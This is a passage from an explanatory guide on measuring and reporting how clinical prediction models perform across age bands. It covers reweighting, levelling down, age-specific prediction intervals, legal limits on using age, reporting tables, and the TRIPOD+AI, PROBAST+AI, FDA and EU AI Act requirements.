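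Retraining can also damage a model that hospitals already use. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes simulations based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. If doctors treat the patients whom a model flags and save some of them, those patients' warning signs will look less dangerous in the new data than they are, and the retrained model will underestimate the risk. If doctors respond to alarms more often for 50-year-olds than for 85-year-olds, the damage will also differ by age.

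### More data and heavier weights

Adding people from the weak band to the training data reduces training variance, with diminishing returns. In the earlier breakdown of the memory-test model, the oldest band had a mean squared error of 81, of which 20 was training variance. If that variance halves each time the band's training data doubles, the RMSE falls from 9 to 8.4 after one doubling and to 8.1 after two. Unlimited data would bring it to 7.8. The added people also have to resemble future patients, and volunteers over 80 who can travel to a research clinic are often healthier than others their age.

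Reweighting multiplies each older person's squared error in the existing data by a number above 1 during training, so that the fitted model is more accurate for older people and somewhat less accurate for younger ones. In the memory-test example, with 600, 320 and 80 people in the three bands, giving each band equal total weight would make the 1,000 people only as informative as about 520 equally weighted ones, which increases training variance.

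Worst-group training repeatedly raises the weight of whichever band has the largest error. It can fail badly when that band's outcome is harder to predict. If the best possible mean squared error is 36 for the oldest band and 12 for the youngest, the method does nothing to keep the youngest band's error below 36. Comparing each band's error with the lowest error achievable for that band avoids this, but that lowest error is hard to estimate.

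Weights also have little effect on a model flexible enough to fit its training data almost perfectly. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that such a model has close to zero training error for every group, so the gap appears only on new people and comes mainly from training variance. They instead generated additional, varied images for the worst-performing group, which they identified using separate data. This improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups in a set of celebrity photographs.

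### When equal error makes everyone worse off

Philosophers use the term levelling down for achieving equality by making the better off worse off. This is easy to do with a predictive model. If the RMSE is 4 for young people and 9 for old people, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 8 to every young person's prediction raises their RMSE to about 9 without helping anyone.

Zietlow and colleagues found that strengthening a penalty for unequal error rates in image classifiers shrank the gap but lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-performing one. Many published methods had the same effect. The usual measures did not reveal this because even a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates for all groups. The researchers recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-performing group instead.

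Defenders of equal-error rules reply that such rules change what developers do. A company that cannot sell a model until the gap is small has a reason to collect data on people over 80, which it might otherwise put off. Defenders also argue that when people compete for limited places, more accuracy for the young can leave the old worse off. If a model identifies high-risk 40-year-olds precisely but gives all 80-year-olds similar middling risks, the younger people take most of the places.

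Neither reply justifies adding noise to a prediction that a doctor uses to treat one patient. In that setting, a more accurate score for a 40-year-old does not harm an 80-year-old. A sensible rule is to accept a change only if, in people not used for training, it improves the weak band and leaves no other band clearly worse. Where people compete for places, the evaluator can check directly who receives them.

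### Prediction intervals by age

If the remaining error is noise, the model can at least give an honest range. The usual method needs people whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training set:

1. Take the absolute errors of the n people in the band and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. For a 90% interval, multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and find the error at that position. With 44 people, it is the 41st.
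3. Add that error to each new prediction in the band and subtract it, to get the upper and lower limits.

If new patients resemble these people, the intervals will contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average.

When error varies with age, one interval width for all ages does not give the intended coverage in each band. In the MMSE model's held-out data, the overall RMSE of 2.43 implies a 90% interval of about ±4 points if errors are normally distributed. That interval would contain the true score for about 94% of people in their sixties but only 81% of those in their eighties. Separate 90% intervals would be about ±3.5 points for people in their sixties and ±5 for those in their eighties.

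Setting intervals by age does not reduce any errors, and it does not work for very small bands. A 90% interval needs at least 9 people in the band and a 95% interval at least 19, and at those minimums the interval's half-width would equal the largest error in the band. Intervals also become less reliable after a shift. In the external data, the ±5 interval would contain the true score of about 87% of people in their eighties, and nearly all the rest would score above its upper limit.

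### Legal limits on using age

Medical models routinely use age as a predictor, but the law restricts its use elsewhere. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The Affordable Care Act lets health insurers charge older adults at most three times as much as younger ones in the individual and small-group markets. US law protects workers aged 40 or over from age discrimination, and EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment unless the employer can justify it. Remedies that correct predictions, fit models or set thresholds separately for each band also use age, so these rules can affect them as well as the original model.

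Removing a demographic predictor can also widen a gap in error. The clearest example is the removal of race from the kidney equations, mainly for social rather than legal reasons. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* reports that the difference in bias between Black and non-Black people was 3.2 units with the 2009 equation, which included race, and 7.6 with the 2021 equation, which does not. Adding cystatin C to the 2021 equation reduced the difference to 3.0. A developer who cannot use age may therefore need better measurements of whatever age stands in for.

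### Limiting who gets a prediction

The simplest way to limit a model's use is to state the ages it covers, as developers of kidney equations already do. CKD-EPI is for people aged 18 or over, and EKFC is for people aged 2 or over. The stated range should include only ages with adequate test results. Neither of the MMSE model's test sets included anyone aged 90 or over, so no evidence supports using it at those ages.

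When a model's use is limited to a narrower age range, the people excluded go back to the previous method, which may be worse. Pharmacists have long based drug doses on the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which its developers fitted to 249 white men, according to the National Kidney Foundation. Before excluding an age band, an evaluator should test the model and the previous method on the same people from that band.

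Clinics can also keep the model and send uncertain cases to a person, as Jannati and colleagues advise for predictions near a cut-off. How near depends on the interval for each age. With a cut-off of 22 and an interval of ±5 for people in their eighties, any prediction from 17 to 27 leaves the decision open. The median MMSE score in the original study was 27, so a large share of people that age would need the standard test anyway, and the tablet task would save little time.

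Human review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model for that age group. A patient's MMSE score can differ by about 4 points when the test is repeated within a few months, without any real change in the patient, so one standard test may not settle the question for someone close to a cut-off. A specialist's assessment would be a better next step for that patient. Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the prediction, so that it does not influence them.

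Sometimes a model should make no predictions for an age band. Without an earlier assessment of the person, the nursing-home tool was not much better than chance at predicting which people aged 80 or over would need help a year later. A home that plans care from such predictions would do better to assess its residents first.

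## Reporting results by age band

To judge whether a model works for a 78-year-old, a reader needs results for people of about that age, the number of people those results cover, and the test conditions.

### The table

Readers can check this version of the memory-test example, which splits the oldest age band at 80. The scores are invented, and the RMSE intervals assume normally distributed errors.

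| Age band | People tested | Observed score, mean (SD) | Mean error (95% interval) | RMSE (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 18 | 0 | – | not tested | not tested |
| 18 to 39 | 600 | 75 (8) | −0.4 (−0.7 to −0.1) | 4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) |
| 40 to 64 | 320 | 70 (9) | 0.0 (−0.5 to +0.5) | 5.0 (4.6 to 5.4) |
| 65 to 79 | 70 | 61 (11) | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.6) | 7.0 (6.0 to 8.4) |
| 80 or over | 10 | 50 (16) | +10.0 (−1 to +21) | 17.5 (12 to 31) |
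| Everyone | 1,000 | 72 (10) | 0.0 (−0.3 to +0.3) | 4.9 (4.5 to 5.3) |

Three notes belong directly under it:

- **Bands:** the evaluators fixed the cut points in a dated protocol before they saw any results.
- **Absent ages:** nobody under 18 took part, and the oldest person was 86.
- **Supported range:** 18 to 79. The clinic can tolerate an RMSE of up to 9 points, and the interval for the oldest band lies entirely above that.

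The standard deviation of the observed scores in each band is a baseline for the model's RMSE, because predicting the band's average for everyone would give an RMSE of about that size. At ages 65 to 79, the model's RMSE is 7 and the baseline is 11. At 80 or over, the model's RMSE is 17.5 and the baseline is 16, so the model may be no better than predicting the average, although the ten people in that band are too few to be sure.

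For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of events replaces the mean and standard deviation, and calibration replaces the mean error. The row for the oldest patients in the Boston intensive care study would show 1,840 patients, about 315 deaths, an average predicted risk 0.3 percentage points below the death rate, and an AUROC of 0.853 (0.829 to 0.875). If doctors act when the risk is above a certain threshold, the row should also show predicted and observed risk near that threshold.

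When a cut-off is applied to the predictions, the table can also count the people in each band whom the model puts on the wrong side. Jannati and colleagues counted these errors for their MMSE model at scores of 20, 22 and 28, but only for each study as a whole. The same counts for people in their eighties would show how many of them would have missed a referral because of the under-prediction.

### Notes that readers cannot reconstruct

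A dated protocol or registration can show that the researchers chose the age bands in advance, but a methods section written after the analysis cannot. If they chose the bands later, the report should label the analysis "exploratory". Barocas and colleagues argue that documenting such choices helps others interpret the results. They also point out that evaluations by outsiders may be more credible, while developers know their own system better, so the report should name who ran the test.

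The people tested in a study may cover a narrower age range than its entry criteria allow. Apheleia-001, the external study for the MMSE model, was open to people aged 50 to 90, but its results include nobody aged 90. Reporting only the entry criteria would therefore overstate the tested range by a year. The gap can be much wider in a study that is open to all adults but recruits mostly people in their fifties.

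Jannati and colleagues handle empty bands well, keeping a row for each one in their tables with a count of zero. They also planned to flag any band with fewer than 20 people as exploratory. That warning is sensible, but the threshold is low, because with 20 people and normally distributed errors, the interval for the RMSE is still about ±31%.

### What published tables leave out

The MMSE tables give intervals for every error measure, but not the spread of true scores in each band. R² does not supply it either. If R² were one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true scores, some of its intervals would almost certainly extend below zero in bands this small. None does, so the published figure is probably the squared correlation between predicted and true scores, which does not change when every prediction is 2.25 points too low.

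A table of differences between bands also needs each band's own score. The differences published in the BMI study had apparently lost their signs, and a reader could notice this only because the study also reported each group's RMSE.

Incomplete tables are part of a wider pattern of poor reporting. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, cite a series of reviews which consistently found that most studies of AI-based prediction models were poorly reported and poorly conducted. Small samples and inadequate assessment of performance were among the reasons. The paper gives no figure for the share of studies that report results by age. A review could count this with four checks on each study:

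1. Does it give the ages of the people in the test set?
2. Does it give any measure of performance by age?
3. Does it give the number of people, and of events, in each band?
4. Does it give an interval for each band's score?

### What standards and laws require

Four documents are relevant to performance by group. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for authors of prediction studies, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for appraising those studies. The US Food and Drug Administration has drafted guidance for makers of medical devices that use AI, and the EU's AI Act sets legal duties for providers of high-risk systems.

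| Document | Status in late 2026 | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRIPOD+AI | Published in April 2024, replacing the 2015 checklist | None, though journals can require it |
| PROBAST+AI | Published in March 2025, replacing the 2019 tool | None |
| FDA guidance | Draft since January 2025, with a final version planned | None, since FDA guidance consists of recommendations |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with the duties on high-risk systems phased in later | Binding once the duties apply |

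**TRIPOD+AI** gives the most specific guidance on results. Collins and colleagues ask authors to report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups (item 23a) and the number of participants and events in each analysis (item 21). The emphasis on subgroups was one of the main changes from the 2015 version. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), by Collins, Moons and colleagues, adds that authors should state any age limits on participation. If the development data lacked a group, the checklist calls for evaluating the model in representative data that include that group.

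However, the checklist lets authors decide which subgroups are "key". The expanded version gives sex and ethnicity as examples under item 23a, and age as an example under the separate item on fairness. The 13-item checklist for abstracts has no item on subgroups, so an abstract can leave out results by age. The abstract of the MMSE paper gives an RMSE for each racial and ethnic group, but for age it mentions only a trend towards under-prediction, without a number. TRIPOD+AI also covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still have nine people in its oldest band.

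PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. None of them, as worded, is about results for subgroups. Two of the questions are whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset and whether the sample size was reasonable. A test set of 1,000 people in which ten are over 80 could pass both. Moons and colleagues also separate bias, which is systematic error in a score, from imprecision, which is the width of its interval. A study could therefore earn a low risk-of-bias rating without reporting any results by age.

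Moons and colleagues say that they built fairness into all four parts of the tool, and they warn that subgroup scores can mislead if the test data do not represent the target population. How much this affects a rating depends on the assessors. In *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, a systematic review of models that predict flare-ups of chronic lung disease, two reviewers rated each study with the tool and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers who care about age can add their own question, since Moons and colleagues describe the tool's questions as a minimum.

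The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what a manufacturer should submit when it seeks permission to sell a device. It recommends results for subgroups of patients and lists age among the characteristics to consider. According to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the submission should also include evidence of performance and labelling that explains the device's limitations. *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that the agency increasingly expects developers to validate performance across representative populations.

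The final version has no firm date. It is on the FDA's B-list of planned guidances, which the agency completes as resources allow. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance topics for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

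**The EU AI Act** is the only one of the four with legal force. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The technical file that the provider keeps for regulators must also cover accuracy for those groups. Neither passage names age or sets a minimum number of people, and "when appropriate" gives providers some discretion. A hospital buying a system could still cite Article 13 when requesting a table of performance by age band.

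The Act's high-risk category includes most AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. As of late 2026, the duties do not yet apply to these devices. The original start date was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

### Wording the conclusion

The four examples below use results from studies described earlier.

| Result | Honest wording |
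| --- | --- |
| Clear difference | "The model's errors were larger for 56 people aged 80 to 89 (RMSE 3.34) than for 46 people under 60 (RMSE 2.08). The ratio was 1.61 (95% interval 1.22 to 2.12). Predictions for the older group were 2.25 points too low on average. This was an unplanned comparison." |
| No important difference | "The error rate was 5.8% for patients aged 22 to 50 and 6.3% for those aged 51 or over. The 95% interval for the difference, −1.7 to +0.7 points, lies inside the margin of 5 points that we set in advance." |
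| Uncertain | "The RMSE was 1.95 days (0.66 to 2.75) for nine patients aged 15 or over and 1.57 days (0.74 to 2.22) for 23 patients under 10. Nine patients are too few to show whether the model is better, worse or equally good for the older group." |
| Untested band | "Neither test set included anyone aged 90 or over. The model's error at those ages is unknown, and we do not recommend using it for them." |

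The first wording gives the size and direction of the problem, which a p-value alone would not. A clinic can also see from it that part of the error is a shift, which may be correctable.

The second makes the strongest claim and needs the most support. Readers need to know the margin to judge whether it was strict enough. The test conditions also matter because, as Barocas and colleagues explain, holding other factors constant can hide a gap. In their example, glasses might reduce a face recognition system's performance more for women than for men, and a test limited to people without glasses would miss that gap. Similarly, if everyone in a memory study had good hearing, the results could not show that a spoken test works equally well at all ages, and the wording should say "among people with good hearing".

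The appendicitis result is uncertain, so reporting "no significant difference between age groups" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the errors were equal. "Validated in adults" is misleading when an age band is untested, because "adults" includes people of 95 even if the study had none.

The MMSE paper's claim that finding few significant differences suggested fair predictions has the same weakness. With 16 people in each band instead of 56 and 46, the same two RMSEs would give a p-value of about 0.06, so by that reasoning a smaller study would have made the model look fairer.

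The paper's captions have the same problem. According to one caption for the held-out data, the interval for the mean error included zero in every subgroup, "indicating no systematic over- or under-prediction". But for the 44 people in their eighties, the interval ran from −1.30 to +0.43, so the model could be predicting their scores more than a point too low on average. The caption for the external data singles out sex as the characteristic with signs of underestimation. The average error was −1.64 points for men and −2.25 for people in their eighties, so a reader who relied on the caption would miss the larger underestimate.
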